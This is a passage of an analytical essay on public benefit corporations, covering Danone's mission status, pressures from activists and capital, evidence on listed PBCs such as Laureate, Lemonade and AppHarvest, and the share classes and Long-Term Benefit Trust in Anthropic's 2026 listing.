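On 26 June 2020 Danone, the French company that makes Activia yogurt and Evian water, became the first listed *entreprise à mission*, or mission company. A company with this French legal status has a purpose and social and environmental objectives in its articles of association. Shareholders with 63.5 percent of the capital took part in the vote, and more than 99 percent of the votes cast were in favor of adopting the status, according to Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020). A Mission Committee of eight outside experts, one director and one employee would oversee progress, a check that Delaware does not require of PBCs.

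Danone's chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, said the company had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. The pandemic closed restaurants and cut sales of bottled water, and Danone's shares fell 27 percent in 2020. In November, less than five months after the vote, the London activist fund Bluebell Capital Partners wrote to a Danone director complaining about the share price under Faber, according to Das in *Danone's CEO In The Spotlight After Activist Calls For Shake-Up*.

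The campaign became public in January 2021. In a letter reported by Food Dive, Bluebell wrote that Danone's shareholders had earned a total return of 21 percent since Faber took over in 2014, compared with 56 percent for the sector. Bluebell did not disclose its stake, which was below 5 percent. In February, Artisan Partners, a US firm that said it was Danone's third-largest shareholder with just over 3 percent, also called for changes in governance and strategy, according to Just Food.

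On 1 March the board tried a compromise, announcing that it would look for a new chief executive and keep Faber as chairman (Danone, 2021). Two weeks later, it removed Faber from both positions. It replaced him as chairman with Gilles Schnepp, a director whom both investors had publicly supported, according to RTÉ's *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure*. By December, Danone planned to replace every director by 2023 except the chairman, the new chief executive and the two employee representatives.

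Danone kept its mission status after Faber left. According to the company, its Mission Committee presented its first annual report to shareholders on 29 April 2021. The business school IMD reports that Bluebell, the activist fund, objected that Faber had failed to strike the right balance between sustainability and shareholder value. Bluebell had not asked Danone to abandon its mission. An activist at a PBC could make the same argument, because the PBC statute also leaves that balance to the directors. The activist could praise the company's purpose and demand a different balance without ever asking for a vote on its status.

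Faber might have lost his job at an ordinary company too. Danone's share price had risen 3 percent since he took over, compared with more than 45 percent at Nestlé and 70 percent at Unilever, and RTÉ reported that his reorganization had divided the board. Still, shareholders' approval of the mission in June 2020 gave him very little protection. Nobody had asked them at the time to accept lower returns for it, and within months some of them wanted a new chief executive.

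### Takeover bids

A buyer can negotiate a merger with the board or make an offer directly to shareholders. The board can block a direct offer with a rights plan like the one craigslist adopted, but the buyer can then try to elect new directors who will cancel the plan.

A PBC's board has more freedom to refuse a takeover bid because it doesn't have to follow the *Revlon* rule of seeking the best price. It might also be able to defend a rights plan by citing the company's mission, which craigslist's directors could not do, but courts have not yet heard that argument from a PBC.

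Being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's shareholders less willing to sell. Black-and-White Capital thought a buyer would pay 37 percent more for Etsy than its share price that morning. A firm offer at such a premium gives every shareholder a reason to replace directors who refuse it. Once a bid becomes public, short-term traders tend to buy shares from long-term holders, hoping to profit when the deal closes. A board that counted on loyal shareholders may find that many have already sold.

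### Pay tied to the share price

Executives who own a lot of stock may favor profit even without pressure from an activist. Suppose Halden is worth $60 billion and its chief executive owns $200 million of its stock. If the six-month delay lowers the company's value by only the $300 million in lost profit, or 0.5 percent, the chief executive loses $1 million. But if investors conclude that Halden will keep falling behind its rivals and the shares drop 10 percent, the chief executive loses $20 million.

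The PBC statute does not regulate executive pay, so the board can tie it entirely to the share price or partly to the mission, as an ordinary company's board can. When Etsy gave up its certificate, Silverman said the company planned to add its social and environmental goals to employees' performance goals for 2018, including his own.

How well a bonus works depends on its size and how hard it is to earn. A $2 million bonus for meeting a safety standard would more than offset a $1 million loss for Halden's chief executive, but it would do little to offset a $20 million loss. If the board sets an easy standard, the chief executive can collect the bonus and launch early anyway.

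### The need for more capital

A profitable company can ignore investors who dislike its purpose as long as its current shareholders support it. But a company that spends more than it earns must keep raising money, and investors can demand control in return, as MPower's lenders did when they got the right to appoint seven directors. A PBC's board must balance the three interests before it accepts such terms, but the statute does not limit how much control the board can give away.

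Investors can also pay less for a company's shares if they expect its mission to reduce profits. A company valued at $10 billion can raise $1 billion by issuing new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones. If investors value it at only $8 billion, it has to issue an eighth. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, and founders hold a smaller share of the votes.

Most of the evidence on whether investors penalize public benefit corporations (PBCs) concerns venture capital, which finances young private companies. Dorff and colleagues collected data on 295 Delaware PBCs that raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. The investors were mostly conventional. Nine of the ten that took part in the most funding by value were traditional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

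PBCs raised smaller rounds, however. Dorff and colleagues found a median of $2 million for PBCs and $2.9 million for ordinary companies backed by the same investors. The gap was small for new startups but wide in later-stage rounds, where the medians were $5 million and $21 million. PBCs still received less after the researchers accounted for the company's age, industry and stage of funding. Investors may have been limiting their risk with an unfamiliar legal form, but the data cannot confirm that.

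Chen and Mezzanotti, who studied more companies over a longer period, found more encouraging results. Among Delaware startups founded from 2013 to 2021, 11.2 percent of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6 percent of other startups. Part of this gap exists because some companies became PBCs only after they had raised money. When the researchers excluded companies that converted and compared startups founded in the same year, the advantage fell to 2.9 percentage points, which still put PBCs about 50 percent above the usual rate.

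They also found that the average deal was slightly larger for PBCs ($20.3 million) than for other companies ($18.8 million). This appears to contradict Dorff and colleagues, but a few very large deals can raise an average without changing what a typical company receives, and the newer data include two more years. Together, the studies suggest that PBC status has not kept startups from raising money, but it is unclear whether a typical PBC raises as much as a similar ordinary company.

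### Why investors accept the form

Dorff and colleagues suggest several reasons profit-seeking funds might back PBCs. A public purpose may attract customers and employees. Promising startups may be scarce enough that investors accept a legal form they would not have chosen. Or investors may expect a PBC to behave like any other company, which would make its purpose little more than marketing. In their data, 94 PBCs that sold to consumers raised slightly more in total than 191 that did not, which fits the idea that investors value a purpose most when it helps sell products.

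Chen and Mezzanotti put more weight on investors who care about social goals. They found that venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with stated social aims. They also studied laws in more than twenty states that restrict public pension funds from considering environmental or social goals when they invest. These pension funds supply over 30 percent of venture capital. After a state passed such a law, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by about 70 percent.

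Chen and Mezzanotti attribute the drop in investment to a change in what investors wanted, because the laws did not forbid anyone to invest in PBCs and the quality of the PBCs that received money, measured by their patents, did not fall. If they are right, much of the money from investors who favor a mission depends on political and social attitudes that can change quickly. A company that relies on these investors may lose their support by the next time it needs capital.

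### From venture capital to the stock market

Venture funds eventually sell their shares, often on the stock market, so they have to consider what public investors will pay. The funds' willingness to back PBCs suggests that they don't expect public investors to pay much less for these companies' shares. Chen and Mezzanotti add that none of the venture-backed PBCs that went public became an ordinary corporation before or around its listing.

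But venture investors have powers that most public shareholders lack. They choose each company, negotiate the terms, often sit on its board and can veto major changes. If they think a founder is using the purpose to excuse poor results, they can step in early. Chen and Mezzanotti acknowledge that the form may work only with this close supervision. Venture funding also can't show how investors will react to a costly purpose, because many venture investors may have invested assuming it would cost nothing.

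Researchers could test whether investors mark down a company's shares for becoming a PBC by comparing the price just before and just after the company announces the change, adjusting for movements in the wider market. But Dammann counted only three PBCs that had converted after listing by the end of 2023, so few that a single earnings report near an announcement could hide any effect.

The other evidence on prices is weak. ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism* reported in 2021 that early data suggested listed PBCs traded at a premium to similar companies, but gave no figures. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that PBC status could cause some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, but nobody knows what the company would be worth without that status.

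Shareholder votes also give some indication of how investors view the PBC form. When Veeva's board proposed becoming a PBC in 2021, more than 99 percent of the votes were in favor. Its general counsel told ImpactAlpha that at least half of the large investors it consulted supported the idea immediately. The same year, an advocacy group called the Shareholder Commons helped put proposals to become a PBC before shareholders at fifteen companies, including Yelp, where the proposal received 11 percent of the vote.

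The companies differ, but the size of the gap suggests that many investors follow the board's recommendation on this question. That helps a mission while the directors believe in it, but the same investors may also follow new directors who propose to drop it.

### Shares with extra votes

Founders can resist much of this pressure by keeping a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose Halden has 100 million shares and its founders own 10 million of them, with ten votes each. They own a tenth of the company but have 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53 percent. They can elect every director and refuse any takeover, even if an activist wins over all the other shareholders.

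This arrangement does not protect against the other two kinds of pressure. The founders' wealth still depends on the share price, and new investors can demand concessions if Halden needs money. The protection can also weaken, because such shares usually become ordinary ones when their owners sell them. If Halden's founders sell half of theirs, they keep only 34 percent of the votes.

Critics object that extra votes protect the founders rather than the mission. Halden's founders own a tenth of the shares, so they bear only $30 million of the $300 million cost of the delay. This makes it cheaper for them to protect hospitals, but also to spend the company's money on a pet project, and other shareholders can't stop either. At Danone, enough votes could have kept Faber in office even if investors were right that he was managing the company badly. At Allbirds, insiders had enough votes to save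 the environmental purpose but gave it up.

In a company's early years, its founders often care more about its purpose than new shareholders do, which is a reason to let them keep control. But founders can change their minds, sell their shares or die. A company can depend less on its founders by giving votes to a body with no financial stake, as Anthropic has done with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The mission then depends on who chooses that body's members and whether they are willing to use their votes against the people running the company.

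## What happened to the PBCs that went public

The first PBC went public in February 2017. Almost ten years later, Allbirds appears to be the only one that has voted to give up its PBC status while publicly traded. Three others left the stock market through takeovers or bankruptcy. Most of the rest seem to have kept their status and their purpose, but hardly any have had to choose publicly between that purpose and a large profit.

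### Eighteen companies

Dammann gives totals for the nineteen PBCs that had traded by the end of 2023 but does not name them. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* (2021) named ten that were listed in August 2021. The table below leaves out one of the ten, because it was a SPAC that had not yet merged with a business, and adds nine companies that have described themselves as PBCs in their filings.

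Ortutay named Lemonade, Veeva and the eyewear company Warby Parker as listed PBCs in November 2026. For most of the others, the latest evidence is older. "No known exit" in the table means no vote, takeover or bankruptcy is known to have ended the company's PBC status. IPO stands for initial public offering.

| Company | Year and route | Purpose in brief | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate Education | 2017, IPO | Diverse education programs | No known exit |
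| Lemonade | 2020, IPO | Insurance with charitable giving | PBC in November 2026 |
| Vital Farms | 2020, IPO | Ethically produced food | No known exit |
| Veeva Systems | 2021, converted after listing | More productive industries, good jobs | PBC in November 2026 |
| AppHarvest | 2021, SPAC merger | Greener farming and better lives in Appalachia | Bankrupt in 2023 |
| Amalgamated Financial | 2021, converted after listing | Socially responsible banking | No known exit |
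| Broadway Financial | 2021, converted after listing | Finance for poorer communities | No known exit |
| Coursera | 2021, IPO | Access to affordable education | No known exit; agreed in 2025 to merge with Udemy |
| Zymergen | 2021, IPO | Materials made with biology | Bought by Ginkgo Bioworks in 2022 |
| Zevia | 2021, IPO | Better health through sugar-free drinks | No known exit |
| Warby Parker | 2021, direct listing | Access to eye care | PBC in November 2026 |
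| United Therapeutics | 2021, converted after listing | New medicines and more organs for transplant | No known exit |
| Vita Coco | 2021, IPO | Ethical and sustainable drinks | No known exit |
| Allbirds | 2021, IPO | Environmental conservation | Dropped by vote in June 2026 |
| Planet Labs | 2021, SPAC merger | Satellite images of environmental and social change | No known exit |
| GreenLight Biosciences | 2022, SPAC merger | RNA products for farming and health | Bought by an investment fund in 2023 |
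| Grove Collaborative | 2022, SPAC merger | Healthier, greener household products | No known exit |
| Anthropic | 2026, IPO | AI for humanity's long-term benefit | PBC in November 2026 |

Without Anthropic, the table has eight IPOs, four SPAC mergers, four conversions and one direct listing. Dammann counted nine IPOs, five SPAC mergers, three conversions and two direct listings, so the table is missing at least three of his companies. He also seems to have left out one of the table's conversions or classified it differently. This may be Broadway Financial, because it became a PBC as part of a merger with another banking company, CFBanc. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Elimination of Statutory Barriers* (2021) described the merger while the shareholder vote was still pending. Dammann and the table both have three companies that stopped filing with the SEC by the end of 2023.

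The counts for the three tests of a kept mission are:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the status | At most 14 of 18 are still listed PBCs |
| Keeping the purpose | At most 14 of 18 are still listed with the same purpose |
| Paying for the purpose | No clear case of a large sacrifice among the 17 that listed before Anthropic |

The first two results match because no company in the table is known to have rewritten its purpose after listing while remaining a PBC. Both are upper limits, since a company could have changed its charter without attracting much attention, even though listed companies hold such votes publicly. The two acquired companies might have kept their purposes under private ownership.

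Anthropic had been public for about two weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to apply the third test. The other seventeen PBCs may well have made sacrifices without disclosing them. But a board that gave up a large sum for its mission would have good reasons to tell customers and employees, so the lack of a clear example is some evidence that none of them did.

In December 2025, the online course provider Coursera agreed to acquire its rival Udemy, in a deal that may have closed already. Udemy's shareholders were to receive Coursera stock worth about 41 percent of the combined company. Because Coursera is the buyer, the deal does not itself end its PBC status, but it would give about two-fifths of the votes to people who had not chosen to invest in its purpose.

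### Laureate: from 25 countries to two

Laureate Education has the longest record of any listed PBC. According to its draft prospectus, it moved its legal home to Delaware and became a PBC in October 2015 as "a demonstration of our long-term commitment to our mission". When it went public, it taught one million students in 25 countries, according to CSRwire's *First Benefit Corporation Goes Public* (2017).

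By February 2026, Laureate Education operated five institutions, all in Mexico and Peru, according to its *Company Announces $150 Million Increase in Share Repurchase Authorization* (2026). The enrollments in its *2025 Annual Report* add up to about 496,000 students, half the number when it went public.

Most of the change came from selling universities. Laureate sold Walden University, an online school in the United States, for about $1.5 billion. It agreed to sell its Brazilian schools to the education company Ser, but then accepted a higher offer from another, Ânima. It used the proceeds of its sales to pay off debt and pay large special dividends to shareholders.

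The sales are the closest Laureate has come to an open choice between profit and purpose, and shareholders profited from them. It is less clear whether students lost anything. The universities stayed open, and the new owners may have run them just as well or better. But hundreds of thousands of students passed to owners with no duty under Laureate's charter to consider them. The sales required no change to the charter, because Laureate's purpose is to benefit society through diverse education programs, which a company can do in two countries as well as in 25.

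Laureate Education's *Annual Report 2024* puts scholarships and discounts for students in Mexico and Peru at more than $485 million. Some of this aid may reduce Laureate's profit, but a university with empty seats can also earn more by charging some students less, and an ordinary company would do the same. Suppose a course is priced at $3,000, teaching one more student costs the university $500, and an applicant can pay only $2,000. If the university grants a $1,000 discount, it earns $1,500 it would otherwise have missed and can report $1,000 of aid.

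Laureate is also profitable enough to do more for students. It earned $171.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from $93.6 million a year earlier, and its board raised the limit on share buybacks by $150 million. Buybacks return money to shareholders that Laureate could have spent on lower tuition. The balancing duty allows this, and a board might reasonably think students already get a fair share. Still, Laureate's commitment to its purpose has not deprived shareholders of returns.

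Laureate has kept its PBC status since losing the strongest legal protection for it. Its earlier owners held high-vote shares that let them block any attempt to remove the purpose, but Laureate Education told investors that these shares became ordinary ones on 29 October 2021 under a term in the charter. The company had called itself a PBC in the Laureate Education (2021) proxy statement that April, and no vote to drop the status has come to light since. Public shareholders may value the purpose, or they may see no reason to remove something that burdens them so little.

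### Veeva: a vote that changed little

Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, had been public for more than seven years when its shareholders voted almost unanimously in January 2021 to make it a PBC. Outsiders can therefore compare its accounts from before and after the change.

Veeva's revenue grew from $1.47 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2021 to $2.75 billion four years later. Its operating margin was about 26 percent in the first of those years and about 25 percent in the last. It fell to 18 percent in between, partly because of an accounting effect after Veeva gave customers a standard right to cancel their contracts early.

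That right may not have been a sacrifice for Veeva's purpose, which is partly to make its customers more productive. The new terms mainly changed when Veeva recorded revenue, and they could also help it win and keep customers. The recovery in the margin suggests that becoming a PBC had no large lasting cost, but so many things affect a growing company's margin that a modest sacrifice would be impossible to see.

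Veeva's purpose also seldom conflicts with profit. Drug companies pay for software that makes them more productive, so Veeva can mostly meet that part of its purpose by making a good product. The promise of high-quality jobs could become expensive if Veeva wanted to cut jobs or move them somewhere cheaper. But the charter doesn't specify a number of jobs, and the board could argue that layoffs protected the remaining ones.

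### Lemonade: charity as a share of sales

Lemonade reports how much of its leftover premiums it gives to charity, so outsiders can partly measure what the insurer's purpose costs. Morrison & Foerster explain that this giving should separate the company's finances from swings in claims. An ordinary insurer keeps more money when it pays out less, so it has a reason to resist claims. Lemonade has less to gain from denying a claim if the leftover money goes to charity.

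The annual gift, which Lemonade calls the Giveback, grew quickly at first:

| Year | Giveback | Revenue | Giveback as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.6 million | $67 million | 0.9% |
| 2020 | $1.1 million | $94 million | 1.2% |
| 2021 | $2.3 million | $128 million | 1.8% |

Going public in mid-2020 did not immediately reduce Lemonade's giving. The company lost money throughout, including about $241 million in 2021, so any gift it made could be called a sacrifice.

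In 2021, however, Lemonade spent about $142 million on sales and marketing, roughly 60 times what it gave away. It advertises its charitable giving, which may attract customers, especially the younger ones it wants. Lemonade also warned in its prospectus that failing to achieve its public benefit could have a "material adverse effect" on its reputation, according to Morrison & Foerster. If the giving does help its reputation and attract customers, it probably brings in enough money to cover at least part of its cost.

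The design also limits how much the purpose can hurt Lemonade. Claims are paid first, so a year of storms and fires leaves less for charities, and Lemonade does not have to make up the difference. The purpose would face a harder test if the leftover money were very large and investors wanted to keep it. The charter sets no minimum gift, so the directors could shrink it, and the safe harbor would probably protect them if they considered the charities before deciding.

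Claims handling could create a more serious conflict. Lemonade's gift weakens one reason to deny valid claims, but an insurer with heavy losses is still under pressure to control its costs. The size of the gift is poor evidence of how the company treats customers who file claims.

### AppHarvest: good jobs in a failing company

AppHarvest grew tomatoes in a huge greenhouse in eastern Kentucky, a region that had lost many of its coal mining jobs. Its purpose included improving the lives of its employees and the surrounding community, and making farming better for the environment. It went public in early 2021 by merging with a SPAC, in a deal that raised about $475 million.

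In August 2021, months after going public, AppHarvest cut its sales forecast for the year from $20–25 million to $7–9 million. It blamed low tomato prices and problems with training and productivity in its new workforce. Its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. AppHarvest had sales of about $9 million and a net loss of $166 million that year, and lost another $177 million in 2022.

AppHarvest workers later told reporters that the greenhouse became dangerously hot and that managers pushed them to work faster. They also said the company, which had promised good local jobs, came to rely on contract workers from outside the region. These are workers' accounts, not court findings. If they are accurate, profit and purpose were in direct conflict. AppHarvest could have slowed the work in the heat and spent longer training local people, but it would have picked fewer tomatoes when it badly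 needed to sell more.

A company that is running out of money has little freedom to slow its work to protect employees. Slower work would have protected them for a while, but they would also have lost their jobs if the company had closed sooner. Directors can't resolve this conflict by applying their balancing duty, because the employees had interests on both sides.

AppHarvest filed for bankruptcy in July 2023, and its greenhouses went to a lender and other growers. As far as anyone can tell, being a PBC did not cause the failure, and an ordinary company with the same costs and harvests would probably have failed too. Going public gave AppHarvest the money to expand before it had learned to run its first greenhouse well, and it made a poor first season a public disappointment.

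### Comparisons with ordinary companies

These histories don't show whether other companies would have behaved differently. Finding out requires a comparison, and the few that exist are small.

Dammann found that listed PBCs had no better environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings overall than similar ordinary companies. His data had ratings for nine PBCs and 145 ordinary companies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groups averaged 0.17 on the environment and 0.38 on the treatment of their workforce. PBCs averaged 0.54 on community and ordinary companies 0.57. The gap on human rights was larger, at 0.11 for PBCs and 0.20 for ordinary companies, but with nine PBCs it could easily be chance.

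These ESG ratings are lower than one might expect from companies with a legal duty to consider the public. But the ratings measure a company's general conduct as raters see it, and a PBC may concentrate on one cause that they hardly capture. An insurer that gives money to charity, for example, gets little credit for it in the emissions category. Many scholars also doubt that the ratings are accurate.

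A more basic limit is that Dammann took each score from the first year the company traded as a PBC. The scores can therefore show whether PBCs started out better than other listed companies, but not whether a few years of pressure from investors changed them. To find out, someone would have to follow both groups for several years and compare how their scores changed.

Dammann's financial figures have the same limitation. In that first year, the PBCs' operating losses before depreciation averaged 17 percent of their assets, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary companies. The difference is not statistically significant. Even if it were, it could have arisen because young, unprofitable businesses chose the form, rather than because they spent money on a mission.

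Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, followed companies for much longer, but they studied startups rather than listed companies. They compared every new benefit corporation they could identify in California's filings for 2012 and 2013 with ordinary corporations formed in the same years, drawn at random from the state's list of company numbers. They excluded older businesses that had converted to benefit corporations, since these had already survived their riskiest years.

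They then looked up each company's official status in 2016 and again in 2025, and counted a company as surviving if California still listed it as active. This is a rough measure, because the state can suspend a working business for unpaid taxes. To check it, they looked at 105 companies that were inactive in 2016 and found that only two had become active again by 2025.

| Companies formed in 2012 and 2013 | Benefit corporations | Ordinary corporations |
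|---|---|---|
| Active in 2016 | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Active in 2025 | 18.2% (18 of 99) | 24.6% (34 of 138) |
| Median life of those that closed | 987 days | 1,031 days |

The benefit corporations did slightly worse on each measure, but none of these differences is statistically significant. For 2025, the data are consistent with a survival rate between 17 percentage points lower and 4 points higher than that of ordinary companies.

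Staples and Sharma conclude that a social mission does not materially affect a startup's survival, but their sample is too small to support so strong a claim. It could easily miss a true gap of 10 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to a founder. The study is better evidence against the idea that the form dooms a company, since most startups of both kinds closed.

It also can't show whether the surviving companies kept their missions. A benefit corporation that dropped its social purpose would still count as a survivor if the state listed it as active, while one that spent generously on its purpose and then closed would count as a failure. Survival matters because a closed company can no longer help anyone, but none of the three tests measures it.

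Research on financial performance often studies companies certified by B Lab instead of PBCs, because they are easier to identify. Staples and Sharma cite a 2024 study by Bringas-Fernandez and colleagues, which found weaker financial results soon after certification and a gap that shrank over time. Perhaps meeting the standards costs money at first. But certified companies have passed an outside assessment and paid for it, so they may differ from PBCs that never applied.

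### Why the record is hard to read

Of the seventeen PBCs that listed before Anthropic, one (6 percent) gave up its PBC status by vote. If the seventeen were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 29 percent.

The eighteen companies in the table are not a random sample, and their histories overlap. Twelve became listed PBCs during the 2021 boom, and many share prices then fell sharply in 2022. The record therefore mostly covers one group of companies in one market cycle. It provides little evidence of how a PBC behaves after ten years of steady growth or after its founders retire.

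These PBCs also chose the form themselves. In 2021, shareholders proposed that fifteen companies, including 3M, Chevron and Facebook, become PBCs, and all fifteen boards opposed the change. Faegre Drinker reports that most of the proposals received 1 to 3 percent support, even though twelve of the companies had signed a public statement by the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, committing to customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. The boards said that they already considered these groups, that the form was untested and that converting would be expensive.

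By contrast, companies asking shareholders to approve the PBC form have told them to expect financial and reputational benefits, according to Richards, Layton & Finger. If these companies later treat workers or the environment well, the law may have helped, or they might have done so anyway. Comparing them with Chevron would not show which explanation is right.

A better comparison would be between two companies that sell the same thing and face the same shock. Clearbrook, the invented maker of water filters, might have a rival with similar sales and no public purpose. If both ran short of factory space, each would have to decide whether to keep making cheap filters for poor districts. If Clearbrook kept its line and the rival closed its own, that would be some evidence that the PBC form helps protect a mission. Twenty such pairs would be fairly strong evidence, but nobody has assembled them.

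The purposes in the table also make such choices rare. Coursera promises access to education and sells courses. Zevia promises better health through sugar-free drinks and sells those drinks. Warby Parker wants more people to have eye care and earns money from glasses and eye exams. Each company can usually serve its purpose by growing. Conflicts do arise, for example over prices for poorer customers, but they tend to be small and gradual, and no single decision makes the news.

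This is a sensible way to design a business, and it may do more good than a purpose that constantly loses money. But it also means that if these companies go years without visibly betraying their missions, that is only weak evidence of what they would do under strain. The purpose was most clearly at risk at AppHarvest and Allbirds, but both businesses were failing, so neither case shows how a healthy company would treat a mission that had become expensive.

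An AI company that promises safety can face a different kind of conflict, because keeping the promise may mean holding back the product it wants to sell. Far more money is also at stake, since Anthropic's offering raised more than $80 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), over 160 times what Laureate raised in 2017. No earlier listed PBC has had to disappoint investors on that scale by withholding a successful product.

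## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Public investors have a claim on its profits, but they cannot outvote its seven co-founders, who jointly hold a special share with just over half of the general vote. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect most of the board. The two shares protect Anthropic's purpose from outside shareholders far better than Delaware's PBC law alone, but how well they protect it from the founders is disputed.

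### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's charter separates the right to its profits from the right to make its decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
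| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

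The founders had no extra votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Such votes are common in technology. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But founders usually lose votes as they sell their shares. At Halden, the invented AI company, the founders would lose their majority if they sold half their shares.

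New stock does not dilute the Class F share held for Anthropic's founders, and each founder can keep a say in how it votes even after giving away 98 percent of their Class A stock. Each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. The Class F share lapses only if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. Three founders who had each given away 98 percent of their Class A stock would own less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic and still control half of the general vote.

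If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 60 percent support among Class A holders would then get 60 percent of the share's votes too, and pass. Outside shareholders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are divided.

Anthropic's largest business partners have no general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both in Class N stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. These shares generally gain votes if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the new votes come out of the 49.9 percent of the vote that Class A holders share.

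### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects three of Anthropic's directors by itself, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. Ortutay reports that the trust also nominates the seventh, but that appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to oversee nominations. Controlled companies are exempt, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The exemption has thus allowed a founder to help decide who fills one of the trust's board seats.

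Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release, but they can advise against it. Three directors are elected by the trustees alone, and the trustees can replace them if they won't listen. If the new directors vote to stop the release and the founders' three directors vote to go ahead, the seventh director decides. The trustees can't remove that director unless the committee agrees. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who object to a decision would need to replace directors to change it, and might not manage to replace most of them.

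Similarly, the founders can't choose the seventh director without the trust. Both sides must agree on the first person to take the seat, and afterwards either can stop the other from replacing a director. A director who understood this could be quite independent of both. All seven directors also owe their duties to the company rather than to whoever elected them, so they might not vote in blocs.

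In early October 2026, Anthropic's trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but could not outvote management, because one of its four seats was vacant, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so the trust would have lost to management if the board had split three to three.

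### What the trustees can decide

The trust has places for five trustees. Zinner reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee, and that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Neither investors nor founders elect trustees, but the founders helped select the first ones.

The trust had four trustees at the time of the October filing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fourth, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined that month. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

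Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover most of these fields well, but none made their name in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He has a point, since trustees without technical knowledge depend on the company to tell them when a model is dangerous. But the trustees' main task is to choose directors, which people who have run large institutions may do better than researchers. They can also hire technical advisers.

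*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article translated in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. The trust can probably stop most of them only through the directors it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy in its registration statement.

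The trustees may at least hear about some dangers in time. The version of the charter that loops read in October required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But a warning is useful only if the trustees can respond quickly, and replacing three directors and holding a board meeting might take weeks, while a company can release a finished model in a day.

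It is also unclear how much the board decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful model. If executives can approve a release on their own, the trust's directors can influence such decisions only if they insist on reviewing them.

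### The votes that would undo these protections

Under Delaware's default rules, Anthropic would give up its PBC status if the board proposed it and a majority of the votes approved. The founders' share alone can supply that majority. On a full board, four of the seven directors must approve the proposal, so the founders' three directors would need one more vote.

Unless the charter sets a further condition, the founders would therefore need only the seventh director's support to remove the PBC status, even if the trustees and every outside shareholder objected. The charter may well set one. Stokel-Walker writes that changes to Anthropic's governance need substantial agreement from several parties, and Popular AI reports that employees' Class E shares carry a vote on specified protections.

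Outside investors would find it much harder to turn the company into an ordinary corporation. Even if they all supported the change, they would have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote. They could win only if the founders were too divided to use their share, and four directors would first have to propose the change.

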